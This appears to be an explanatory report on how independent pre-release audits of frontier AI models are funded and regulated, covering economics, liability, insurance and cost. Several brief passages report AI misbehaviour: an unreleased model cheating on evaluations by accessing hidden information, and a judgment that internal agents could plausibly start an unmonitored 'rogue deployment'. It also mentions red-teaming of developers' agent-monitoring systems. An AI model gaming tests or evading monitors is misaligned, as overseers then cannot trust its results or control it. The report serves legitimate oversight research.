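# Public financing of independent audits of AI models before release

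## What a pre-release audit involves and who pays for it now

In a pre-deployment audit, an outside organisation examines an AI model and its developer's safety claims before the developer releases the model. The developer is the company or group that trains the model and decides whether to release it. The auditor may be a firm, a nonprofit or a university group. Most audits include evaluations, which test what a model can do or tends to do, or how well its safeguards hold. An evaluation might test whether a model can break into a computer network, or whether it will help with a biological weapon when a user disguises the request.

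Audits take skilled staff, computing power and time. Developers and charitable donors pay for much of this work. Governments also pay, largely through public evaluators (government bodies that test models themselves), such as the UK AI Security Institute and CAISSI, the US Commerce Department's testing centre (called CAISI until autumn 2026). Public financing of independent audits, by contrast, directs tax money, or money that companies must pay under public rules, to auditors outside government. It can use grants, loans, revolving funds that lend the same capital repeatedly, or compulsory fees. The few such programmes that exist for AI are new.

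### From access to report

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as outsiders using non-public information to check a developer's claims about safety and security, and to measure its systems and practices against relevant standards. The paper covers "frontier" developers, whose general-purpose models are at most a year behind the best in existence.

An auditor first needs access to more than the public product, which shows the model only with its filters on. Brundage and colleagues say an auditor may also need the model's internals, records of its training, figures on how the company allocates computing power, governance records and interviews with staff. Developers have legitimate secrets to protect, so the two sides negotiate access. A common compromise is to show the most sensitive material to a few members of the audit team, on the developer's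 premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement.

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a California nonprofit that tests advanced models, has had unusually wide access to AI companies' models. For its first Frontier Risk Report, summarised in METR's *Progress Report* (2026), it examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and private information about how those companies used them. METR concluded that AI agents already in use inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge. Outsiders could not have reached this conclusion from the released products.

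The auditor then tests for dangerous capabilities by giving the model hard tasks and recording which ones it completes without step-by-step help. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* lists some of METR's subjects: long software projects, exploitable security flaws, acquiring resources, and behaviour that could undermine the tests themselves. METR found such behaviour in an unreleased OpenAI model, which repeatedly cheated on difficult evaluations by accessing hidden information. An auditor therefore has to check how a model reached its score as well as the score itself.

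Safeguards need a different kind of test, called red-teaming, in which the auditor acts as an attacker. In March 2026 METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and had found several new vulnerabilities. In October it reported a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, by one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group. These exercises took little labour, but very few people can do them.

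The auditor also compares the developer's written claims with the evidence. METR has done this for individual sections of Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company gives its own view of the dangers. Outside checking does not always finish before a release, even when the developer cooperates. For example, METR published its reviews of two sections of the August 2026 report in October and November.

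Last, the auditor reports its findings. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, propose that a finding should hold only for the version and setting that the auditor examined. They also want "insufficient evidence" to count as a proper result, so that a developer gains nothing by withholding material. They cite accounts of developers limiting access and allowing very little time for testing. Brundage and colleagues would have findings lapse automatically once the assumptions behind them stop being true, which can happen within days or weeks of an audit. Audits are therefore a recurring cost, and a grant for a single report buys only short-lived assurance.

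### Testing a model and auditing a company

A test of a model measures a specific capability, such as whether this version can carry out a cyberattack of a given difficulty. An audit of a company covers the developer's conduct, including whether it guards the model against theft, follows its own safety policy, and gives anyone the authority to stop a release. A model can pass every test even if its developer would have released it after a failure.

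Brundage and colleagues argue for the wider kind of audit. They say that risk arises from digital systems, computing hardware and governance together, and that a model can do harm without being released to the public. In January 2025, METR similarly argued that testing before public deployment is not an adequate way to manage AI risk, because a model can be dangerous while only its developer is using it.

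Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" to describe how much an audit proves. At the lower levels, the auditor relies on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At the top level, the auditor can rule out significant deception by the company. They place the best current practice at level 1, recommend level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers, and consider levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible, technically or organisationally. A sponsor therefore cannot currently buy the strongest form of audit at any price, but could fund research that might make it possible.

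Kalkar and colleagues think even this wider view is too narrow. The same model may draft emails in one office and screen job applicants in another, and they think only the second use may warrant an outside check. They want auditors to examine AI products where people use them, as well as frontier models at the companies that train them. That would multiply the number of possible audits and bring in customers far poorer than those companies.

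Spending on model tests rises with the number of releases, while a company audit continues, and costs money, whether or not a release is near. The company audit also needs people who understand security and corporate governance.

### Developers, donors and governments

Developers set the terms of most outside evaluations. Kalkar and colleagues describe two routes. A developer can agree to let an evaluator in, though it has no particular reason to, or it can commission and pay the evaluator, which creates a conflict of interest. Either way, the developer largely decides what the evaluator examines and what the public learns. In a developer-pays model, the audited company chooses its auditor and pays it directly. The counterpart in finance is "issuer pays", where the company selling a bond pays the agency that rates it.

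METR is the best-known alternative to auditors paid by AI companies. Donations fund most of its work, and METR says it has taken no funding from AI companies. It also refuses donations from, or directed by, employees of frontier AI companies. Its first institutional-scale funding came through The Audacious Project, a philanthropic initiative housed at the conference organisation TED. According to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024), the initiative raised about $38 million for a joint project between METR and the research organisation RAND, including about $17 million for METR.

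The sums have since grown fast. METR estimated in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) that each of its three main lines of work could make good use of about $5 million in 2026, or $15 million in all. By 14 August 2026 it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, nearly five times that amount. Donors may pay these commitments over several years, so the figure is not an annual budget. It shows that philanthropists can quickly fund an auditor with a reputation, but it is much weaker evidence about the prospects of a new one.

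METR's independence is qualified in two ways. It already receives some public money. The UK AI Security Institute is among its supporters, and a small part of its income comes from a technical assistance contract with the European AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator. Developers also give it what it calls "significant free tokens", meaning free use of models that other customers pay for. Some free use is hard to object to, because an evaluator has to run the model it is testing. But METR also uses the tokens for research and engineering, where they are closer to a subsidy in kind.

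Refusing company money has not settled doubts about METR's independence. Critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, point to its links with people who work at Anthropic or have invested in it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. The field is small, so the people who can test frontier models tend to know the people who build them.

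### The Anthropic and Accenture agreement

The largest sums announced for outside evaluation come from a developer, Anthropic, and a consulting firm, Accenture. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on AI companies to slow the pace at which they improve their models, and promised to place independent evaluators inside his own company. Six days later Anthropic named the first of them in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work. It covers red-teaming, tests of safeguards, and alignment assessments, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intended.

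"Embedded" evaluators work inside Anthropic with access comparable to an employee's. They can observe a model during training, follow decisions about how Anthropic builds and deploys it, and question staff. Anthropic also expects them to verify that it keeps its safety commitments and to report incidents. As described, this role is much closer to auditing a company than to testing a model. Anthropic acknowledged that no standards yet exist for what such evaluators may see or how they should report, and it kept responsibility for the safety of its models.

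Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work, an average of at least $200 million a year each. These figures are expected investments, so they don't measure the price of an audit or add up to $2 billion in fees. Accenture's share looks like an ordinary business investment, since the deal is non-exclusive and the firm plans to do similar work for other AI developers. Anthropic plans to bring in more evaluators.

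For now, Anthropic pays Accenture directly. The company said there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation and that in the long term the money "should come from pooled or government sources", a position it had taken in a policy framework in June. Until then, it plans different arrangements with different evaluators, as reported in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation*. Under one, still under discussion in September, METR would use its own money to try out parts of embedded evaluation.

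Companies rarely say that someone else should pay their auditors. Anthropic gives up little by saying so while no pooled fund exists, and such a fund would spread the expense across its competitors. Still, it helps anyone proposing a public scheme that a developer with ample money has accepted that paying for its own audits is a poor long-term arrangement.

Accenture, which assesses Anthropic's Claude models, also earns money when customers adopt them. In December 2025 the two companies had announced a joint business group to sell and install Claude in other companies, with training on Claude for about 30,000 Accenture staff. On the day of the September announcement, more than 100 AI researchers signed a public letter asking, among other things, that evaluators have no other significant commercial business with frontier developers. It is hard to see how Accenture could meet that condition.

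### Which laws create demand for audits

Developers that pay for audits today usually do so voluntarily. Several American laws passed in 2026 deal with AI audits, but most regulate or approve auditors without requiring anyone to hire one. Many use the term independent verification organization (IVO) for a private auditor that government licenses or designates to check AI systems.

The exception is Illinois, where Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026. Dougherty (2026), reporting for Capitol News Illinois, described its requirement for annual independent audits as the first in the nation. The requirement applies to "large frontier developers", which have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had, with their affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Such a developer must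 hire a third-party auditor every year from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after it first qualifies if that is later.

The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the Act's section on safety frameworks, which requires it to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The audit report must assess the company's internal controls, describe any material departures from the rules and explain the auditor's methods. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. Kalkar and colleagues classify the Illinois law as model-level, but the audit it requires is mainly of the company. Audits also follow a fixed schedule rather than model releases, so a developer could release a model in February and not be audited until December. The Act therefore creates a market for auditors but does not guarantee an audit before any particular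 release.

The Act keeps the developer-pays model but restricts it. The developer selects the auditor and may pay it, but neither the fee nor its size may depend on the findings, and neither party may have a financial interest in the other. The Act's definitions do not include "financial interest", which leaves room for dispute over whether a consulting firm's large unrelated contracts with the developer would count. A developer that skips the audit faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. For a company just over the revenue threshold, the first penalty would be at most 0.2% of annual revenue.

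A separate section of the Act requires each large frontier developer to pay a small fee from 2027, set as a pro rata share of what the state spends on administering the law. The fee covers the state agency's costs and none of it goes to auditors, but an AI statute now includes the principle that developers share the public costs they create.

California took the other approach with two laws in September 2026. SB 813, as Kalkar and colleagues describe it, lets a state agency designate organisations as IVOs if they show expertise, independence and documented methods. Developers do not have to use one. AB 1405, signed into law on 9 September, sets up a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. After that date, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered" audit without registering, and registered auditors must follow rules on independence, according to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB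 1405* (2026). A committee analysis for the California Assembly shows that the July 2025 version of the bill defined a "covered" audit as one that another state law already required. AB 1405 does not itself require any audits. Auditors pay annual registration fees into a state fund, which pays for the register once the legislature appropriates the money.

Connecticut's HB 5222, passed in May 2026, starts a pilot in which the state may approve up to five independent verification organizations (IVOs) to assess AI systems against risk standards that the state sets. Taking part is voluntary, but a company that passes can use the result as supporting evidence in a civil lawsuit, which gives companies a reason to pay for an audit.

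Federal audit requirements are still only proposals. The FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in July 2026, would require very large frontier developers to be assessed every six months by IVOs licensed by the Commerce Department. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft from June, includes a similar six-monthly audit and would override some state laws. Illinois allows a developer to comply with the state Act by meeting a federal standard that the state has recognised, provided the standard includes independent audits at least roughly as strict as the state's own.

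| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Must a developer buy an audit? | Provisions on money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Law; audits start in 2028 | Yes, once a year, if it is a large frontier developer | Developer may pay the auditor, whatever the findings; large developers share the state's costs |
| California SB 813 | Law | No | None listed by Kalkar and colleagues |
| California AB 1405 | Law; register due by 2029 | No | Auditors pay annual fees to the state |
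| Connecticut HB 5222 | Law; pilot scheme | No | None listed by Kalkar and colleagues |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Bill in Congress | Yes, every six months, for very large frontier developers | None listed by Kalkar and colleagues |

Kalkar and colleagues compare these measures in a table that lists who approves the auditors, whom each measure targets and which risks it covers, but not who pays.

### Three financing gaps

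People who call for public funding of AI audits often have different shortages in mind, and fixing one may do nothing to fix another.

A start-up or a university group may train a model that deserves outside scrutiny but have no budget for an audit. The Illinois Act does not require such developers to hire an auditor. Those that cross the computing threshold but have revenue of $500 million or less must still publish basic information about a new model and report critical safety incidents. Not having to hire an auditor spares them an expense they might not survive, but their models go without an audit unless a donor, a customer or a government pays for one.

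Auditors can be short of capital because they have to recruit specialists, write tests and secure their computers before their first client pays. Security alone is expensive. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, although it believes they reached nothing sensitive. The law also adds a deadline. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* estimates that the 2028 start in Illinois gives the field roughly a year and a half from the bill's passage to build the necessary expertise. Accenture can finance that preparation itself, but most new nonprofits and small consultancies cannot. If nobody lends or gives them the money, the work will go to large firms that may already sell other services to the developers they audit. However, METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, has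 said that it struggles to hire enough researchers despite the money it has raised.

The richest developers, such as Anthropic, can pay for any audit now on offer, but an auditor hoping for next year's contract has a reason to go easy on the client. Illinois forbids fees that depend on the findings, but the developer still picks the auditor and can pick a different one the following year. A grant or cheap loan to such a company would spend public money on an audit it can already afford, and the auditor would still be working for the company it audits.

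## Why markets and lenders underfund independent audits

A developer deciding whether to buy an audit weighs the fee and the delay against the losses the audit might prevent. Most of those losses may fall on other people, and the developer has little financial reason to count them. Economists explained versions of this problem in used cars, nuclear plants and student loans long before it arose in AI. Their explanations call for different remedies, and only some involve public money.

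### Harm that falls on outsiders

If a criminal uses a model to shut down a hospital's computers, the patients suffer although they never dealt with the developer. Economists call such harm an externality. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to AI, arguing that developers of advanced models risk imposing severe and unpredictable harm on people who never agreed to it, and that this calls for government intervention. In the paper's study of nine American auditing regimes, government bodies took a larger part in audits where outsiders could suffer serious harm, as in aviation. The study describes who audits in each industry but does not measure how well the arrangements work.

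Contracts can deal with some of the harm. A bank that buys access to a model can negotiate who pays if the model leaks its customers' data. The hospital patients have no such contract, as the Institute for Law & AI pointed out in its comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025). They rely instead on liability, the legal duty to pay for harm one has caused. The institute favours liability because it grows with the risk and leaves the choice of precautions to the company, which often knows best which ones are cheap. If courts always made developers pay in full, developers would buy every audit worth its cost, and audits would need no subsidy.

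Liability fails when a company cannot pay for the harm it causes. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) is the standard analysis. Someone with $30,000 treats a $100,000 judgment like a $30,000 one, because there is nothing more to collect. Similarly, a power company with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in damage, because it can lose at most $100 million.

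Shavell (2005) formalises the argument in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*. Let x be the cost of taking care, p(x) the probability of an accident at that level of care, h the harm and y the company's assets. Society does best when x + p(x)h is as small as possible. The company minimises x + p(x) × min(y, h), where min(y, h) is the smaller of its assets and the harm. If y is below h, some precautions worth their cost to society are not worth it to the company. The company may also enter a business that it would avoid if it had to pay for all the harm.

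The problem is milder under a negligence rule, which makes a company pay only if it took too little care. A company that takes proper care owes nothing, so even one with modest assets may find that care worthwhile. If courts treated an independent audit as part of proper care for an AI developer, small developers would have a much stronger reason to buy one. But courts have had little occasion to decide what care developers owe, as AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* notes.

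### Buyers who cannot judge safety

Customers might pay a careful developer more if they could recognise one. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) shows that a market can disappear when buyers cannot judge quality. Suppose used cars vary evenly in quality from 0 to 2. Owners value a car at its quality, and buyers value it at one and a half times its quality, so every car ought to change hands. But buyers cannot tell the cars apart, so all sell at one price, p. Only owners whose cars are worth p or less will sell, so the average car on offer is worth p/2 to its owner and 0.75p to a buyer. Whatever p is, no buyer will pay it, and no cars are sold.

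Customers buy AI models for abilities they can check themselves, such as writing good code, but they cannot tell whether a model's safeguards would withstand three weeks of expert attack. A developer that spends heavily on safeguards therefore earns little extra from them, and part of the benefit goes to its competitors because customers come to trust AI products in general.

An audit could fix this by showing customers which developers are careful. Akerlof describes schools in a similar role, certifying the abilities of workers whom employers cannot assess, and adds that the certifier has to be credible. But auditors are also hard to assess. Most readers could not tell a clean report based on months of testing from one based on a few days. The thorough auditor charges more and finds more faults, so a developer that only wants a certificate has reason to hire the less thorough one.

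### Tests and findings that rivals can use

A good test costs much more to develop than to copy. Suppose a new test for biological-weapons risk costs $4 million to develop and would save each of ten developers $1 million. It is worth $10 million to the ten together, yet none of them would pay for it alone. A developer could keep its test secret, but then outsiders could not check the results or compare them with anyone else's. Audit findings also benefit developers that did not pay for them. An auditor who discovers a new method of getting past one model's safeguards may have found a weakness in several, so rivals get a warning without paying for the audit, while the developer that paid gets the bad publicity.

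Stein and colleagues urge auditors to develop their tests on open models and share the methods. This would help the field, but an auditor who does it gives away work that competitors can sell. Unsurprisingly, donors pay for much of the shared work. For example, the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage founded AVERI, a nonprofit institute that promotes audits and develops standards for them but does not conduct them. *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (Kahn, 2026) reports that AVERI had raised $7.5 million of its $13 million goal at launch, largely from philanthropists. Brundage and colleagues want governments and developers to join philanthropists in funding research on the strongest forms of audit, which nobody can yet perform. Of the market failures discussed here, this free-rider problem gives the most direct support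 for public spending, because even if developers were liable for harm, each would still wait for another to pay for the test.

### The cost of waiting

An audit can delay a release while competitors go ahead. Kalkar and colleagues describe an industry in which companies race to market and treat safety measures as an obstacle. Anthropic warned in the prospectus it filed in October 2026 for its initial public offering that additional safety testing could affect its competitive position, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). It also warned that the rest of the industry might not adopt similar safety measures, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. Companies list even unlikely risks in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so these warnings show that Anthropic recognizes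 the competitive pressure, but they don't show how much a delay would hurt it.

A developer that waits three weeks for an audit may lose customers to rivals that don't, and it has no way to make them wait. If every developer waited, none would be at a disadvantage. A grant for the auditor's fee doesn't address this problem, but a law requiring all developers to wait would remove much of it, at least among the companies it covers.

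### A worked example

Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of causing $100 billion in harm, and an audit would halve that chance. The audit would reduce the expected harm from $100 million to $50 million, so it is worth $50 million to society.

The developer has $2 billion to lose, and an audit would cut its expected loss from $2 million to $1 million. The audit costs $700,000, an illustrative price for a reference audit, and the delay costs another $3 million. The developer would spend $3.7 million to save $1 million, so it declines, even though the audit's value to society is more than 13 times its cost.

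Changing one assumption at a time shows which of them matter.

| Assumption changed | Value to society | Value to developer | Cost to developer | Does the developer buy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $50 million | $1 million | $3.7 million | No |
| The audit causes no delay | $50 million | $1 million | $0.7 million | Yes |
| The audit removes all the risk | $100 million | $2 million | $3.7 million | No |
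| The developer has $10 billion to lose | $50 million | $5 million | $3.7 million | Yes |
| Courts make the developer pay only half the time | $50 million | $0.5 million | $3.7 million | No |
| The chance of harm is 0.005% | $2.5 million | $0.05 million | $3.7 million | No, and society should not want it to |

The developer refuses the audit because of the delay and its own limited assets. Without the delay, it would buy the audit and come out $300,000 ahead. With the delay, it would need at least $7.4 billion at stake for the audit to be worth buying. Even a perfect audit would save this developer only $2 million, which is less than the combined cost of the fee and the delay. A grant covering the whole $700,000 fee would also fail, because the developer would still be giving up $3 million to save $1 million. To change its mind, a sponsor would have to offer at least $2.7 million or shorten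 the delay.

Nobody knows the true values of the numbers used to calculate whether the audit is worthwhile for society. It isn't if the chance of disaster is below about 1 in 13,500, or if the audit removes less than 3.7% of the risk, and it removes none if the developer ignores the findings. However, the example probably overstates society's loss from the delay. If a customer buys a rival's model during the wait, the rival gains the sale the developer loses, so society loses only the benefit that customers go without altogether.

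The example also leaves out the audit's commercial benefits. If a clean report brought in $2.7 million in extra profit, the developer would break even, and private demand would be enough to fund the audit.

### Why a bank would refuse the loan

A small developer may want an audit but lack the cash. A bank that finances a delivery van can repossess the van if the borrower stops paying, but an audit produces a report, much of it confidential, that no one else would buy. If the auditor finds a serious flaw, the developer has to postpone or cancel the release and loses the income it meant to use to repay the loan. The bank also benefits from a favourable report, so borrowing adds another party that would prefer the auditor to find nothing.

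Charging more interest may not compensate a bank for the risk of a loan, as Stiglitz and Weiss (1981) explained in *Credit Rationing in Markets with Imperfect Information*. If a borrower's project succeeds, the bank receives only what it is owed. If the project fails, the bank receives whatever the borrower has left, plus any collateral. The bank therefore cares a great deal about failure, but it cannot tell which applicants are likely to fail. When it raises the interest rate, the safest applicants leave first because they expect to repay in full, while those who doubt they will ever repay are less put off. A higher rate can also push borrowers towards riskier projects, since a safe, modest success no longer covers the interest.

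Suppose half the developers applying for a $700,000 audit loan have a 95% chance of repaying, and the other half, who have private doubts about their models, have a 65% chance. The average is 80%, so the bank needs 25% interest to break even. It would be owed $875,000 on each loan and collect $700,000 on average. At that rate, some of the confident developers will skip the audit. If they all do, the bank collects an average of $568,750 and loses about $131,000 per loan. To break even on the developers who remain, it would need 54% interest, and very few audits are worth borrowing for at that rate.

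A bank in this position sets a moderate interest rate and turns some applicants away, including people who look just like those it accepts and who offer to pay a higher rate. Economists call this credit rationing. Stiglitz and Weiss claimed only that it can happen under plausible assumptions.

The market can also vanish. *The Allocation of Credit and Financial Collapse* (Mankiw, 1986) models student loans in which borrowers know their own chances of repaying and banks do not. In one version, every student's education has the same expected return, and repayment chances are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. Banks lend only if that return is at least twice what they could earn on a safe investment, which leaves many worthwhile courses unfunded. A government guarantee can revive the market even if officials know no more about the borrowers than the banks do. When returns differ, though, the guarantee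 also draws in students whose courses are not worth the cost, and taxpayers cover the defaults.

Selling shares is another way to raise the money, and most AI start-ups already fund themselves this way. Stiglitz (1995) notes in *A Unifying Theory of Credit and Equity Rationing* that later economists found that rationing disappears from the 1981 model if entrepreneurs sell shares instead of borrowing, although other models produce rationing in share markets too. But start-up investors, like the developer in the worked example, have no reason to spend $3.7 million to save $1 million.

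A bank has good reason to refuse this developer a loan, because the audit would lose the developer money however it was financed. Credit rationing matters for borrowers who could expect to repay, such as a small developer whose largest customer insists on an audit, or a new auditor who has to hire staff before the first contract arrives. A public loan might help either of them, but it would not help a developer whose audit would almost entirely benefit other people.

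### Developers that can already pay

The strongest objection to public money is that the developers whose models cause the most concern are rich. Anthropic raised about $81 billion when it sold shares to the public in November 2026. It had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of the year, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, and agreed to pay SpaceX's AI business roughly $3.1 billion a month for computing power once all the capacity was available. At that rate, $700,000 buys about ten minutes of computing. The company also reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the half-year, but the price of an audit would add almost nothing to it.

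Such a company does not fit the worked example either. If it had $100 billion to lose and courts were certain to make it pay, the audit would be worth the full $50 million to the company as well as to society. With only a 7.4% chance of having to pay, the audit would still be worth $3.7 million to the company. But a delay would cost it far more than $3 million. Its revenue averaged about $90 million a day in early 2026, so if an audit held up an important release for several weeks, the lost sales could easily outweigh the benefit. Paying the auditor's fee from public funds would barely affect the company's decision about whether to commission an audit.

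The problem is that the company chooses its own auditor. The Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* makes this criticism of the main American proposals for licensed private auditors, known as IVOs. The remedy is to have someone other than the developer choose the auditor, though the developer could still pay.

Subsidizing audits also raises a fairness objection, because it makes potential victims pay for a risk that the company creates. An externality is a reason to charge the company instead. Stein and colleagues recommend funding public evaluators and outside auditors from both public budgets and industry fees, so taxpayers would still bear part of the cost.

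The objection is right about the largest developers. It is weaker against public spending on shared test methods, because a rich developer has no more reason than a poor one to finance tests for its rivals. Small developers are a harder case. One argument for a minimum-assets rule is that a company too poor to check a dangerous model should not release it. Shavell objects that such rules shut out useful businesses along with reckless ones. In his example, a chemical plant could cause several million dollars of damage but has expected losses of only about $100,000. A requirement to hold $2 million would exclude an owner who was willing and able to pay the $100,000. A subsidised audit keeps a similar AI developer in business and makes it safer, but the developer still does not bear the full expected harm from its models. A subsidy that is too generous will attract companies that should have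 stayed out.

### Customers and investors

Private buyers may demand audits without government help. Brundage told Kahn that large businesses might want proof that the models they buy work as promised and have no serious hidden risks. Investors might want the same proof before putting billions of dollars into a developer. He added that shareholders could sue a listed company that had neglected audits if an accident later sank its share price.

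Business customers can push developers to have models audited by refusing to buy, and a contract worth $2.7 million in profit would reverse the decision in the worked example. But customers pay to avoid harm to themselves. A bank will ask whether a model leaks account details or makes costly errors. It has much less reason to pay for tests of whether a stranger could use the model to design a pathogen.

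Investors care about the value of their shares, which cannot fall below zero however much damage a company's models cause. Anthropic's prospectus listed 93 pages of risks, including the possibility that new models would arrive too quickly for the company to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Investors reportedly ordered about six times as many shares as were on sale, according to Hunton's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. They may have judged that the price allowed for the danger, but they did not make an independent audit a condition of buying. Disclosing a risk in detail also makes a company harder to sue for concealing it.

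### Compulsory liability insurance

Insurance is the most serious private alternative because an insurer that underestimates the danger loses its own capital, so it has reason to choose a demanding auditor. The Institute for Law & AI therefore proposes mandatory insurance in place of certifiers that developers choose. Even without a mandate, insurers already often test an AI system in simulations before they cover it, which amounts to an audit, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*.

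Shavell's 2005 paper shows why the insurance might have to be compulsory. A person with $100,000 who could cause $1 million in harm gains little from a policy, since much of the premium pays for losses that victims would otherwise bear. Without insurance, reducing the chance of an accident by 0.1 percentage points saves this person $100. With $500,000 of cover, and an insurer that can see the improvement, the same precaution lowers the premium by $500. A company required to insure therefore has a reason to consider harm beyond its own assets.

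All this depends on whether the insurer can observe how careful the customer is. If it cannot, it charges careful and careless customers the same, and Shavell finds that compulsory cover then tends to weaken the incentive to take care. A fully insured developer would then gain nothing by preventing an accident. Insurance and audits therefore depend on each other, and someone has to develop the tests before an insurer can rely on them. The Institute for Law & AI notes that insurers sometimes pay for such research, as car insurers have done with headlight design, because they keep part of the savings. They are more likely to do so in a large, established market than in a new one.

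The amount of cover on sale is also far too small. In October 2026 the reinsurer Munich Re offered a policy covering up to $50 million of losses from errors by AI models. In the worked example, an audit that halved the risk would reduce the fair premium on that policy by $25,000, which is less than 4% of the audit's price. The developer would need about $5.4 billion of cover, on top of its own $2 billion at stake, before the audit paid for itself. The head of Testudo, a British AI insurer, said that the biggest developers would gladly buy billions of dollars of cover but that nobody sells it. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident, as quoted in National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*. A law that required $100 billion of insurance for an AI product would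 in effect ban it today, while requiring only $50 million would hardly change anyone's behaviour.

Insurers have meanwhile been limiting what they cover. By the middle of 2026, they had filed 2,369 exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies across 49 states, according to Hunton. Some specialist AI policies also exclude systems whose workings the customer cannot explain. This may be temporary, since exclusions also spread in cyber insurance before a dedicated market developed. That market took time partly because companies hid many attacks, which left insurers with little data on how often attacks happened or what they cost. The Institute for Law & AI adds that the threats kept changing even after insurers had collected their own data. AI insurers face both problems, and they cannot use past claims to price the risk of a disaster that has never happened.

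More data would not solve the problem of correlated losses, which hit many policyholders at once. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies of $50 million each, and each policy has a 1% chance of a full claim each year. If the claims are independent, as car crashes mostly are, the insurer expects about ten a year, costing $500 million, and will very rarely see more than 20. Now suppose all 1,000 customers use the same AI model, and a single flaw would trigger every claim together. The average cost is still $500 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $50 billion in the other. To survive that year, the insurer has to keep $50 billion available, and it will charge its customers for doing so.

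Financial markets have more capital than insurers do. AI Frontiers suggests "catastrophe bonds", whose investors earn high interest in ordinary years and lose their money if a specified disaster occurs. Regulators could require developers to issue them. The bonds could cover larger losses than today's policies, though only up to the amount invested. Investors would need audits to judge the risk. Trout (2024) proposes that a government programme, rather than private insurers, cover AI disasters. Developers above a set threshold would have to join, and the programme would charge each one according to the risk it creates. Trout accepts that governments are also "judgment-proof" against existential risks, because no treasury could pay for a loss on that scale. Charging developers in advance could still discourage dangerous releases, but the government would have to pay someone to assess how dangerous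 each model was before it could set the charge.

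## What an audit costs and what governments spend on testing

Most of the cost of an audit is the time of a few specialists, who are expensive because independent auditors and government agencies compete with AI developers to hire them. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's top science official, told a House committee in July 2026 that the experts CAISI needs could easily earn more in the private sector, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

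### What an auditor has to pay for

Testing a model takes more skilled labour than asking it questions and counting the right answers. Results depend on scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a long task, so evaluators try several versions to see what the model can do at its best. They also read hundreds of pages of its written reasoning, partly to check whether flawed questions caused its failures. This description comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, which in May 2026 worked out what CAISSI would need to do its job.

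Every attempt at a task uses computing power. A developer can supply it free when the auditor works through the developer's service, as METR's arrangements show. An auditor that runs the model itself has to rent or buy chips.

Some tests require a copy of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without its safeguards, so the auditor needs a very secure place to keep them. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes a government facility with no connection to outside networks. The facility would need only 128 to 512 advanced chips, compared with the 16,000 that Meta used to train one of its Llama models. Much of the difficulty is security, because the facility would have to withstand attacks by foreign governments. The memo cites researchers who believe no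 existing data centre could. An auditor can avoid the expense of a secure facility by working on the developer's premises, but then depends on the developer's machines and permission.

Auditors also need outside experts. Few AI specialists can judge whether a model's advice on growing a virus would work, and some of the relevant knowledge is classified. IFP expects CAISSI to work with other government departments to develop tests for biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. A private auditor has to hire consultants and may be unable to get the classified information.

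### Estimates for a US testing centre

IFP starts with a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington in 2025. It multiplies this by 1.8 to cover benefits, offices and administration, which gives about $350,000 a year for each technical employee. The multiplier is close to the ratio in the accounts of CAISI's parent, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). IFP then adds 10% for other overhead, followed by 10% of the new total for contracts and grants and 8% of it for computing.

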